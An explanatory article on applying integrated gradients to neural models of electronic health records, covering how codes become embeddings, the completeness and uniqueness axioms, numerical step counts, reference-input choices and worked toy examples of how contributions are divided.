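# Integrated gradients for models of patient histories, and what cohort-averaged contribution scores show

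## What does it mean to explain a prediction made from a patient's history?

A clinical sequence model is a neural network that takes a patient's medical record as an ordered list of dated codes and outputs a risk, such as the risk of dying within three years or of developing a particular cancer. Researchers train these models on electronic records from hospitals and general practices, which can cover millions of people. A trained model consists of so many numerical weights that nobody can tell from reading them why one patient received a high risk and another a low one. Attribution methods partly address this by giving each entry in a patient's history a number for its contribution to a single prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed one widely used method, integrated gradients, for neural networks in general and tested it on images,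 text and chemistry. Medical researchers have since applied it to patient records.

### From dated codes to a risk

An invented patient, a 69-year-old woman, has a short record. A model has to estimate on 1 February 2024 how likely she is to die within three years. That day is the index date, and the model may use only entries up to then.

| Visit | Date | Age | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
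| 1 | 14 March 2009 | 54 | J45.9 | Asthma |
| 2 | 2 June 2016 | 61 | E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes |
| 2 | 2 June 2016 | 61 | drug code | Metformin |
| 3 | 20 January 2021 | 66 | I50.9 | Heart failure |
| 3 | 20 January 2021 | 66 | drug code | Bisoprolol |
| 4 | 9 November 2023 | 68 | J18.9 | Pneumonia |

The diagnosis codes come from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and drugs have their own code lists. Each entry reaches the model as a token, one item from a fixed vocabulary. The model in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) has more than 65,000 tokens for ICD-10 diagnoses alone, plus others for drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. Numerical test results have to be converted into tokens. Du and colleagues did this by sorting each result into one of ten bands according to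 where it fell among all the results in their data, so a very low sodium result and a very high one give the network different inputs.

A network calculates with numbers, so it replaces each token with an embedding, a vector whose values it has learned in training. The code alone would lose the timing. BEHRT, the model with which Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *BEHRT*, carried a design from language processing over to health records, therefore adds up four vectors for every diagnosis. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which extends BEHRT, gives the sum as

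h = e_code(c) + e_age(a) + e_pos(p) + e_seg(s)

where c is the diagnosis, a the patient's age at the time, p the position in the sequence, and s one of two labels that help to set one visit apart from the next. For the woman's pneumonia the network adds the vector for J18.9 to the vector for age 68 and to those for position and visit. Not every model adds. In TRisk, a descendant of BEHRT for patients with heart failure, Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, lay the vectors for code, age and visit number end to end and compress the result back to the length of one.

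The vectors then pass through the body of the network. A recurrent network processes them one at a time and updates a running summary of the patient after each. A transformer processes the whole history at once, and each of its layers recomputes every entry's vector from a weighted mixture of all the entries, which is called attention. Li and colleagues preferred the transformer because recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. However, the embeddings must then encode the order of the entries, since a plain transformer would give the same output for a shuffled history. Some models combine the two designs.

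In all of them, the effect of one code can depend on the others. Pneumonia may raise the output more in a patient who also has heart failure than in one who doesn't. Such interactions are much of the reason to use a network, but they also make it hard to divide the credit among the codes.

The network condenses the history into a single vector and computes one number from it, the logit. The logit is the log-odds of the outcome, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of the outcome. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, converts the logit into p. If the woman's logit is −0.4, her predicted probability of dying within three years is 0.40.

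The logit and probability scales rank patients in the same order but space them differently. A step from 0 to 1 on the logit scale raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a step from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. Contribution scores are in the units of whichever output the researcher chose. *CardioLoom* (2026), which describes a model for electrocardiograms, computes them on the logit. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) computes them on the probability, for a recurrent network that follows vital signs in intensive care. Survival models such as TRisk output a curve giving the probability of still being alive at each moment after the index date, and Rao and colleagues read the 36-month risk off that curve. A score of 0.2 may therefore mean different things in different papers.

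### One signed number for each entry

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a comparison input x′ as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The comparison is needed because saying that something made a difference implies a case without it. They call x′ the baseline, but in clinical studies that word usually means the date of prediction, so "reference input" is a safer name. For a patient history, the reference input is typically a set of embeddings filled with zeros, meant to represent no information. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the straight line from the reference input to the real history.

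For the invented patient, the scores on the logit scale might be +0.9 for heart failure, +0.7 for pneumonia, +0.2 for diabetes, −0.1 for metformin, −0.2 for bisoprolol and −0.3 for asthma. Entries with positive scores raised the model's output, and those with negative scores lowered it. Published examples are similar but longer. Du and colleagues show the record of a hypothetical 40-year-old woman to whom their model gives a 60% probability of losing control of her asthma. Dozens of codes in the record are shaded by the sign and size of their scores. The intensive-care study also scores the words of clinical notes, and gives the doctor a short list of terms that raised the predicted risk, such as "poor prognosis", and another of terms that lowered it, such as "transfer to step-down".

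The +0.9 shows only that the heart-failure code raised this woman's output, in this model, compared with this reference input. It does not show how the model treats heart failure in general, because in another patient the same code may appear with other entries and score 0.3. Researchers who want the general picture collect the scores of many carriers, the patients whose histories contain the code, and combine them into one cohort score, usually by averaging. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it a practical requirement that an explanation method scale to hundreds of thousands of patients, since single cases do not characterise a model.

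A network trained only to predict can give a high score to a cause of death, to an early symptom of the fatal illness, or to a code that doctors enter only for people who are already very sick. A high score for heart failure therefore does not establish that heart failure shortens lives. Some researchers distinguish between explaining the model and explaining the disease. *BiPETE* (2025), a study of alcohol and substance use disorder, treats its scores as a reflection of the model's "internal reasoning rather than absolute risk". This interpretation avoids reading the scores as facts about the disease, but it assumes that they do reflect the model's reasoning.

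### Faithful scores and believable ones

Most clinicians would stumble over the −0.3 for asthma. Why should a chronic lung disease lower anyone's risk of death?

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recounts that one method, which produces readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The data did contain this pattern, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the group chose logistic regression for use on patients, and Caruana gives the asthma rule as the reason. A network could have learned the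 same pattern without anyone noticing.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, think that the model has been wrongly blamed in later retellings. It was trained to estimate how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, and its estimates for asthmatics were correct. Its users wanted to know how likely a patient is to survive if sent home. That is a causal question about what would happen under a different treatment, and the model was not trained to estimate this. On this view, another team made a mistake in 2015 when they repaired a later version by changing the weight for asthma by hand.

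Suppose a network has learned this pattern and an attribution method gives asthma −0.3. The score is faithful because it accurately reflects what the model does, but implausible because it contradicts what clinicians believe. If a second method gave asthma +0.3 for the same network, clinicians would find the score convincing, but it would misrepresent the model. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was right.

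Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. People who already understood the model would not need an explanation, and those who don't can only compare it with their own idea of how the prediction should work. Testing whether explanations make users more successful does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's calculation.

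Clinical papers often defend contribution scores by showing that they match medical knowledge. Du and colleagues, for instance, support theirs by pointing out that the top codes for worsening asthma (severity codes, inhalers, obesity) are established risk factors. This agreement is some evidence for the scores, since an accurate model probably does use strong, well-known predictors, and a method that missed all of them would be suspect. But a method that ignored the network and favoured codes from a textbook would agree even more closely. An auditor most needs to see where the model departs from the textbook, and a preference for plausible scores would hide those cases.

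Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of patient, rather than reject it because of one counterexample.

### What researchers want the scores for

The most immediate use of an explanation is to check a model before anyone relies on it. Fan and colleagues call interpretability essential for auditing clinical models before deployment, and the asthma rule is the standard argument for it. Lasko and colleagues criticize the 2015 repair but credit that work with exposing the problem through a readable model. Such surprises are not rare. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reports a study of pneumonia deaths in hospital data from 1989, using models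 simple enough to plot the risk for each variable. The risk jumped at some levels of blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, rather than rising smoothly, which the study attributes to doctors who changed treatment at certain values. An auditor wants to find such patterns, so implausible scores are the most useful ones for this purpose, provided they are faithful to the model.

A clinician needs to know the reasons for an individual patient's predicted risk. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can judge it. If the woman's high risk rests mostly on a pneumonia code that her doctor knows to be a clerical error, the doctor can discount the prediction. However, *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make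 wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that clinicians may see causes where the system has found only correlations. For example, a doctor might mistakenly read a score of −0.2 for bisoprolol as proof that the drug is protecting the patient.

The third use is to discover risk factors that medicine has overlooked. If a network finds patterns in millions of records that nobody told it to look for, its highest scores might point to such factors. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested in 2017 that developers could use attributions to extract insights from a network. This is harder with health records because the entries depend on what doctors decide to do as well as on what is wrong with the patient. Du and colleagues note of their own laboratory results that some tests are mostly ordered for inpatients, so a high score may partly reflect where and why a doctor ordered the test. They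 want their findings read as hypotheses.

Auditors and researchers looking for risk factors are both interested in more than a single patient, and they usually publish a ranking of codes by average contribution across a cohort. Rao and colleagues, whose ranking has cardiac arrest and secondary lung cancer at the top, present it both as insight into the model's "decision-making processes" and as evidence of underappreciated risk factors. But each score in such an average originally described one prediction for one person. What does ranking the averages show about the model?

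## How does integrated gradients divide a prediction among its inputs?

Integrated gradients calculates a patient's scores from gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, this rate is the input's coefficient. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners often check linear models by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. For a neural network, the obvious counterpart is to multiply each input by its gradient. This takes little computation, because standard software obtains the gradients for all the inputs at once by working backwards through the network.

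### Why one gradient is not enough

A gradient describes how the output changes only in the immediate neighbourhood of the patient's record. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output increases by 1, and x must be responsible because it is the only input. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is zero and x gets a score of zero.

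Clinical models that output a probability have the same weakness. The gradient of the probability p with respect to any input equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the predicted risk is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. In a patient with many serious diagnoses, every code could therefore score close to zero, even though the codes together raised the predicted risk to 99%.

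### The path from the reference input to the patient

Integrated gradients avoids this by taking the gradient all the way from the reference input x′ to the patient's actual input x. All the inputs move together along a straight line. At a fraction α of the way the input is x′ + α(x − x′), so α = 0 is the reference input and α = 1 is the patient. The score of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

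The integral is the average gradient over the path, and the factor in front of it is the distance the input travels. In the single-input network, x equals 2α, so the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) use the same network but report a score of 2, apparently because they multiplied by the distance without averaging over the whole path.

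Their slip is easy to catch, because the scores have to add up to the change in the output. This property is completeness, and it follows from how the output changes along the path. When α increases by a small amount dα, input i moves by (x_i − x′_i)dα and changes the output by its gradient times that distance. The total change in the output over this small step is the sum over all the inputs:

dF = Σ_i (∂F/∂x_i)(x_i − x′_i) dα

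Now add up the small steps from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), since the changes in a quantity along a path always add up to its final value minus its starting value. On the right, the part that belongs to input i is exactly its integrated gradient. So

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof of completeness has to account for kinks in ReLU networks, where no gradient exists. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that the condition in the original paper was too weak. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path, so an isolated kink doesn't affect the result. But the function max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of two inputs, has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the formula is undefined on that path.

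By completeness, a patient's scores add up to the difference between the model's logit for that patient and its logit at the reference input. The six scores of the invented 69-year-old woman add up to 1.2 and her logit is −0.4, so the logit at the reference input is −1.6, a risk of about 17%. Her scores account for the difference between this 17% and her predicted risk of 40%. A reference input with a different logit would change the total to be divided.

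### A patient with diabetes and weight loss

Two codes are enough to show how the method treats an interaction. Suppose a model predicts some cancer from the formula

logit = −4 + 0.5d + w + 2dw

where d is 1 if the history contains diabetes, w is 1 if it contains weight loss, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is the interaction, which raises the logit only in patients who have both codes.

| Diabetes | Weight loss | Logit | Probability |
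|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −4.0 | 0.018 |
| yes | no | −3.5 | 0.029 |
| no | yes | −3.0 | 0.047 |
| yes | yes | −0.5 | 0.378 |

The logit is 3.5 higher for a patient with both codes than for a reference input with neither. Along the straight path from the reference to the patient, d and w both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for diabetes is 0.5 + 2w, or 0.5 + 2α on the path, so it rises linearly from 0.5 to 2.5 and averages 1.5. The gradient for weight loss is 1 + 2d, or 1 + 2α, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2.0. Each input changes by 1, so its score equals its average gradient. The scores are 1.5 for diabetes and 2.0 for weight loss, which sum to the 3.5 difference in the logit.

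Each code's score is its own coefficient plus 1, which is half of the interaction. Lerma and Lucas explain this split geometrically, using a square with d along the bottom and w up the side, and a path from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. For the product dw, the share of d is the area under the path and the share of w is the area above it. The diagonal path cuts the square in half, so each code gets half of the interaction. A path that runs along the bottom and then up the side has no area under it, so weight loss gets the whole interaction. Both paths satisfy completeness, since the two areas always add up to the whole square.

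The equal split depends on the form of the interaction as well as on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, when the reference input is zero, integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to the exponents of its factors. In 2dw both exponents are 1, so the split is equal. If the term were 2d²w, diabetes would get two thirds of it, and the scores would be 1.83 for diabetes and 1.67 for weight loss. The two formulas give the same logit for every patient, because d is always 0 or 1 and so d² equals d. The order of the two codes reverses because the formulas differ at the fractional values between the reference input and the patient.

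On the probability scale, the amount to divide is 0.378 − 0.018, or about 0.360. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, so the two scores are

diabetes: ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)(0.5 + 2α) dα ≈ 0.159

weight loss: ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)(1 + 2α) dα ≈ 0.200

where p is the probability at each point of the path, at which the logit is −4 + 1.5α + 2α². Before rounding, the scores sum to 0.360. Diabetes gets 44% of the total here and 43% on the logit scale. The small shift arises because most of the rise in probability comes near the end of the path, where the interaction has made the two gradients more alike. No conversion factor turns one set of scores into the other, since the factor p(1 − p) changes along the way and has to go inside the integral.

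### Deletion and Shapley values

A more intuitive approach is to delete a code and run the model again. Without diabetes, the patient's logit falls from −0.5 to −3.0, a drop of 2.5. Without weight loss, it falls to −3.5, a drop of 3.0. The drops sum to 5.5, although the two codes together raised the logit by only 3.5. The excess of 2 is the interaction, which disappears when either code is deleted, so the sum counts it twice. When codes duplicate each other, the drops sum to too little. If the logit were −4 + 3d + 3w − 3dw, either code alone would raise it to −1 and the second would add nothing. Deleting one code from a patient with both would have no effect, while integrated gradients would give each code a score of 1.5.

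Deleting an input and rerunning the model is still the right calculation for some purposes. Suppose the doctor knows that the diabetes code in the first model is a clerical error. The patient's correct risk is then 4.7%, the model's output without the code. Subtracting the contribution score of 1.5 from the logit would instead give −2.0, or a risk of 12%, because the score is only diabetes's share of a joint effect.

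Shapley values also produce shares that add up. They come from game theory, and many researchers compute them with software called SHAP. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, define an input's Shapley value as the average change in the output when that input switches from its reference value to its actual value, across every order in which the inputs could switch. The example has two orders. If diabetes comes first, it adds 0.5 and weight loss then adds 3.0; if weight loss comes first, it adds 1.0 and diabetes then adds 2.5. The averages are 1.5 for diabetes and 2.0 for weight loss, the same as the integrated gradients. On the probability scale the two methods give different results, with Shapley values of 0.171 and 0.189. Shapley values depend only on the outputs for the four combinations in the table, so replacing 2dw with 2d²w would not affect them. It would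 change the integrated gradients, which depend on the model's behavior between the reference and actual values. The number of combinations doubles with every added input, so exact Shapley values are impractical for long histories and researchers have to approximate them. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that mixtures of real and reference values could produce misleading outputs because they resemble nothing in the network's training data. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, raise the same objection to integrated gradients for time series, because its path runs through scaled-down inputs that may be absent from the model's training data.

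| Method | Diabetes (logit) | Weight loss (logit) | Sum | Diabetes (probability) | Weight loss (probability) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the patient × input | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0.588 | 0.705 | 1.293 |
| Deletion | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.678 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.360 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.171 | 0.189 | 0.360 |

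The plain gradient does worst on the probability scale, where its scores sum to more than any probability can change.

### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Several methods produce scores that add up, so completeness alone cannot justify choosing one of them. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to choose using axioms, which are properties they think every attribution method should have. They had considered experiments, but found none that could distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model.

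The first axiom is sensitivity. If the reference input and the actual input differ in only one entry and produce different outputs, that entry must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the single-input network. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any entry that does not affect the output.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which compute the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with zeros as the reference input, integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Two older methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, give the two networks different scores.

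Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the models' scores. If a hospital averages the logits of five networks, for example, the contribution scores for the combined model must be the averages of the five sets of scores. Linearity also allows one to score the diabetes formula term by term, with 0.5 for diabetes, 1 for weight loss and then the interaction. Symmetry requires two inputs to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and their values are equal to each other in both the patient and the reference input. The codes are interchangeable in 2dw, so symmetry and completeness together give each a score of 1. Symmetry does not determine the split for 2d²w, where the codes are not interchangeable.

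Economists had used such axioms for decades to study how to share costs. For example, several hospital departments might share a laboratory whose total cost depends on all their demands in a complicated way. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution that amounts to raising all the demands in proportion, from zero to their actual levels, and charging each department, per unit, the average cost of adding one more of its units along the way. If the model's output replaces the cost and the codes replace the departments, the charges are the integrated gradients.

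Sundararajan and colleagues relied on this literature to make the stronger claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Path methods add up gradients along a path from the reference input to the actual one. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that respects symmetry. Later researchers found errors in both claims.

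Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, traced the first error to a difference between costs and network outputs. The theorem from economics assumes that the total cost never falls when a department demands more, and that no department gets a negative bill. A network's output can fall when a code appears, and negative scores are a normal part of the method. Without the economists' restrictions, the four axioms also allow methods whose paths double back, which the theorem had excluded. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which states that if the output never falls as inputs move from their reference values towards their actual ones, no input may get a negative score. They prove that the methods satisfying this axiom together with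 completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths that never turn back. Shapley values belong to this family because they are averages over the paths that switch on one input at a time.

The second error is the claim that only a straight path satisfies symmetry. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight whenever two inputs share the same starting value and the same final value, and curved otherwise. Symmetry constrains the path only in the first case, so this path satisfies it too. Lerma and Lucas consider the path artificial and see no reason to use it, but it disproves the uniqueness claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored the claim by also requiring that scores stay the same when an input's units change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path along which no input reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies both requirements.

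They offer several other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, but they doubt that any attribution method is best for all purposes. Someone who accepts one of these sets has a sound reason to prefer the method. The proofs do not show that the axioms are right for medical records or capture everything a reader wants to know about the model.

### Computing the integral in steps

For a real network nobody can solve the integral with pen and paper. The computer takes the gradient at m points along the path and averages them:

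IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

In the diabetes example, this sum with m steps gives 1.5 + 1/m for diabetes and 2 + 1/m for weight loss on the logit scale. One step gives 2.5 and 3.0, which are the plain gradients at the patient's record. Ten steps give 1.6 and 2.1, and fifty give 1.52 and 2.02. The total exceeds the true 3.5 by 2/m, which is 0.2 with ten steps and 0.04 with fifty.

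This excess is the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the computed scores and the actual change in the output. It is a convenient check because it requires only two more runs of the model, one on the patient and one on the reference input. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the size of the gap equals the numerical integration error in the sum of the scores. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate limit on such errors from how quickly the gradient changes between neighbouring points. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves the limit. A network whose output bends sharply along the path therefore needs more steps.

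Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its output was so far from linear. They recommend using more steps whenever the scores fail to add up. Du and colleagues computed the scores for their asthma model with software built on Captum, an open-source library. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* defaults to 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces and weights the points to reduce the error. That rule is exact for the diabetes example on the logit scale. But Captum reports the completeness gap only when the user asks for it, so a researcher who keeps the default settings will not see whether 50 steps were enough.

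Individual scores can also be wrong when the gap is small. Consider the output x² − y², with zeros as the reference input and 1 for both x and y. The exact scores are 1 and −1. With one step, the sum gives 2 and −2, twice the correct size, but the gap is zero because the errors cancel in the total. Similar errors could occur in a patient history where some codes raise the risk and others lower it.

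The remedy is to check whether the scores themselves stop changing as the number of steps grows. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models of the Earth system, compares the scores from m steps with those from 2m and also checks the completeness gap. In one comparison, four steps recovered 99.42% of the predicted temperature change, but the gap varied a lot from case to case, and the study suggests eight steps on a local machine with a graphics processor. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies a similar check to a related method that divides the output among routes through an image network. Even with the fewest steps, the gap was below 1% of the change in output. The study also compared the individual contributions with their values at 512 steps, and at 64 steps the errors were at most a hundredth of the size of a typical contribution.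 These networks were easy to integrate, and a network for patient histories may need more steps.

Where the points fall can matter as much as how many there are. In an example from Walker and colleagues, the logit of an image network rose from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. They argue that gradients from the rest of the path, where the output is nearly flat, are mostly noise, and they propose weighting each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point. However, scores weighted as they define no longer satisfy completeness. In the diabetes example, the weighted scores would sum to about 13.6 on the logit scale, instead of the actual change of 3.5.

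Integrated gradients needs one gradient calculation per step for each patient. Du and colleagues chose it over SHAP and deletion because the number of steps does not depend on the length of the history. Deleting the codes one at a time from a history of 512 tokens, the maximum in their model, takes 512 runs, while integrated gradients takes 50 gradient calculations at Captum's default setting. Each gradient calculation processes the whole history, however, so longer records take more computation. For the 4,108 test patients in their study of asthma control, 50 steps would require 205,400 gradient calculations, which is manageable on modern hardware.

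The amount of computation rises quickly when a network needs many steps or when researchers use several reference inputs. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of a language model, used 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of five others. The final calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting earlier runs and checks.

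## How is the method applied to a history of codes, and what choices change the scores?

The method worked in the diabetes example because the two inputs could take any value between 0 and 1. A clinical sequence model receives each code as an index, its number in the vocabulary. If pneumonia is token 4,172, token 4,173 might be a knee operation. A small increase in the index means nothing, so the output has no gradient with respect to it. Researchers therefore start the calculation one stage later, at the embeddings, whose values can change continuously.

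### From embeddings to one score per token

Let e_t be the embedding of token t in the patient's history, with D dimensions, and let e′_t be the vector at the same place in the reference input. Integrated gradients treats each dimension as a separate input, and the researcher adds up the results to get one score for the token:

A_t = Σ_{j=1}^{D} (e_tj − e′_tj) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_tj dα

Here e without a subscript stands for all the embeddings in the history, which move together along the path. *ExBEHRT* (Rupp, Peter and Pattipaka, 2023) extended BEHRT with procedures, laboratory tests, body mass index and smoking status, and used a 288-dimensional embedding for each token. A history of six tokens then has 1,728 scores, and summing over the dimensions reduces them to six, one per token. Completeness still holds, because adding the scores within each token and then across tokens gives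 the same total as adding them all at once.

Du and colleagues add up the signed scores, while Rupp and colleagues add up their absolute values. The difference matters whenever the dimensions of a token disagree. Suppose three of the invented patient's codes had only two dimensions each:

| Code | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
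| Pneumonia | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | 1.3 |
| Asthma | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

Summing absolute values moves heart failure from first place to last and hides that asthma lowered the output. The totals also no longer add up to the change in the output. Absolute values also depend on the directions of the axes in embedding space, which are arbitrary. If one rotated all the embeddings and built a first layer that undoes the rotation, every patient would get the same prediction. The signed sums would also stay the same, since each is the dot product of two vectors that rotate together, but the absolute sums would change.

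BEHRT and related models add the vectors for an entry's code, age, position and visit, so all four have the same gradient. If ḡ_t is the average gradient along the path for entry t, the code contributes (e_code − e′_code)·ḡ_t and the age contributes (e_age − e′_age)·ḡ_t. A researcher can report these contributions separately or together. Rupp and colleagues value being able to separate them because attention weights cannot do so, since the network adds the vectors before it computes attention. For one woman who died three months after a diagnosis of blood cancer, they showed that diagnoses and procedures had much larger totals than other kinds of input. Du and colleagues, by contrast, score a laboratory test jointly with its result.

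### Vectors that match no code

Halfway along the path from a zero vector, the pneumonia token's vector has half of each value in the real pneumonia embedding. No code in the vocabulary has this vector. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that the network was trained only on real words, so its gradients at such points may be a poor guide to how it processes real inputs. Training on patient records likewise constrains the output only at real codes. Two networks could give the same output for every real code and still differ at points between the embeddings, as the formulas with 2dw and 2d²w did between 0 and 1.

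The problem is milder for models that take test results as numbers. The midpoint between sodium values of 139 and 155 is 147, which a real patient could have. But Jang and colleagues object that a whole series of scaled-down measurements may look unlike any patient's.

In networks of the BERT family, the scores also depend on whether the path starts before or after the vectors are standardised. Before the first attention layer, these networks subtract the mean of each summed vector's values and divide by their standard deviation. Halving the vector halves both quantities, so the standardised result stays the same. If the path starts from zeros before this operation, nearly all of the change in output happens very close to the start, and fifty evenly spaced steps can miss it. The computed scores would then be close to zero for every code, although a large completeness gap would be a sign of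 the error. Starting the path after the standardisation avoids the problem.

### Zeros, padding and masks

Du and colleagues use all zeros as their reference input. This is simple, but nothing in training makes the zero vector represent "no information". Suppose we add the same vector c to every embedding and change the first layer to subtract it. Predictions for real patients stay the same, but a zero vector in the new network is equivalent to −c in the old one, so the reference output and the scores can change. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because it applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, including vectors that correspond to no code. A reference built from a token in the vocabulary avoids the problem because its embedding shifts with the others.

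One such token is padding, which is added to short histories so that all histories have the same length. *BiPETE* uses a sequence of padding tokens as its reference. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues against this practice in language models because the padding embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to the embedding of a meaningful word. If a clinical model's padding embedding lay close to the one for diabetes, diabetes codes would appear to contribute little in every patient.

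Enguehard prefers the mask token to padding as the reference. Many networks learn the mask's embedding in a first round of training, by predicting hidden entries from the rest of the sequence. Rupp and colleagues, for instance, select 15% of a patient's diagnosis codes and replace most of them with masks. Enguehard compared the two references on film reviews by removing the 20% of words with the highest scores and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For one network and one set of reviews, it fell by 0.25 when integrated gradients started from padding and by 0.45 when it started from masks. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input, which requires no reference, gave a fall of 0.11 in both sets of results, so a change in the test itself probably does not explain the improvement.

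In a patient record, the two tokens also represent different comparisons. Padding means there is no entry, while a mask means there is an entry whose code is hidden. Someone with six unknown diagnoses is probably sicker than someone with none, so a model might assign a higher risk to a history of masks, leaving less of the predicted risk to attribute to the real codes. A history made up entirely of masks is also unlike the training examples, in which most codes were visible. Masks are not always an option, either. BiPETE's developers skipped the training that uses them, so their model has no trained mask token.

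### Typical patients and real patients

Researchers can also compare the patient with another patient instead of with an empty record. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, trained recurrent networks on the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Their reference is a patient who had the same measurements at the same times, but whose results all equalled the population median. They had already rescaled each kind of measurement so that its median was zero. The score for measurement i at time t is therefore

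A_it = x_it × (1/50) × Σ_{k=1}^{50} ∂F(kx/50)/∂x_it

where x_it is the rescaled result. The scores show how a patient's departures from typical values changed the predicted probability. In one example, the patient's level of consciousness stayed low for two days while sodium and blood pH rose, and the scores for two different networks mostly agreed in direction. But the scores from the standard network jumped abruptly even where a measurement had barely changed. Those from a network that kept the measurements separate until the end were smoother.

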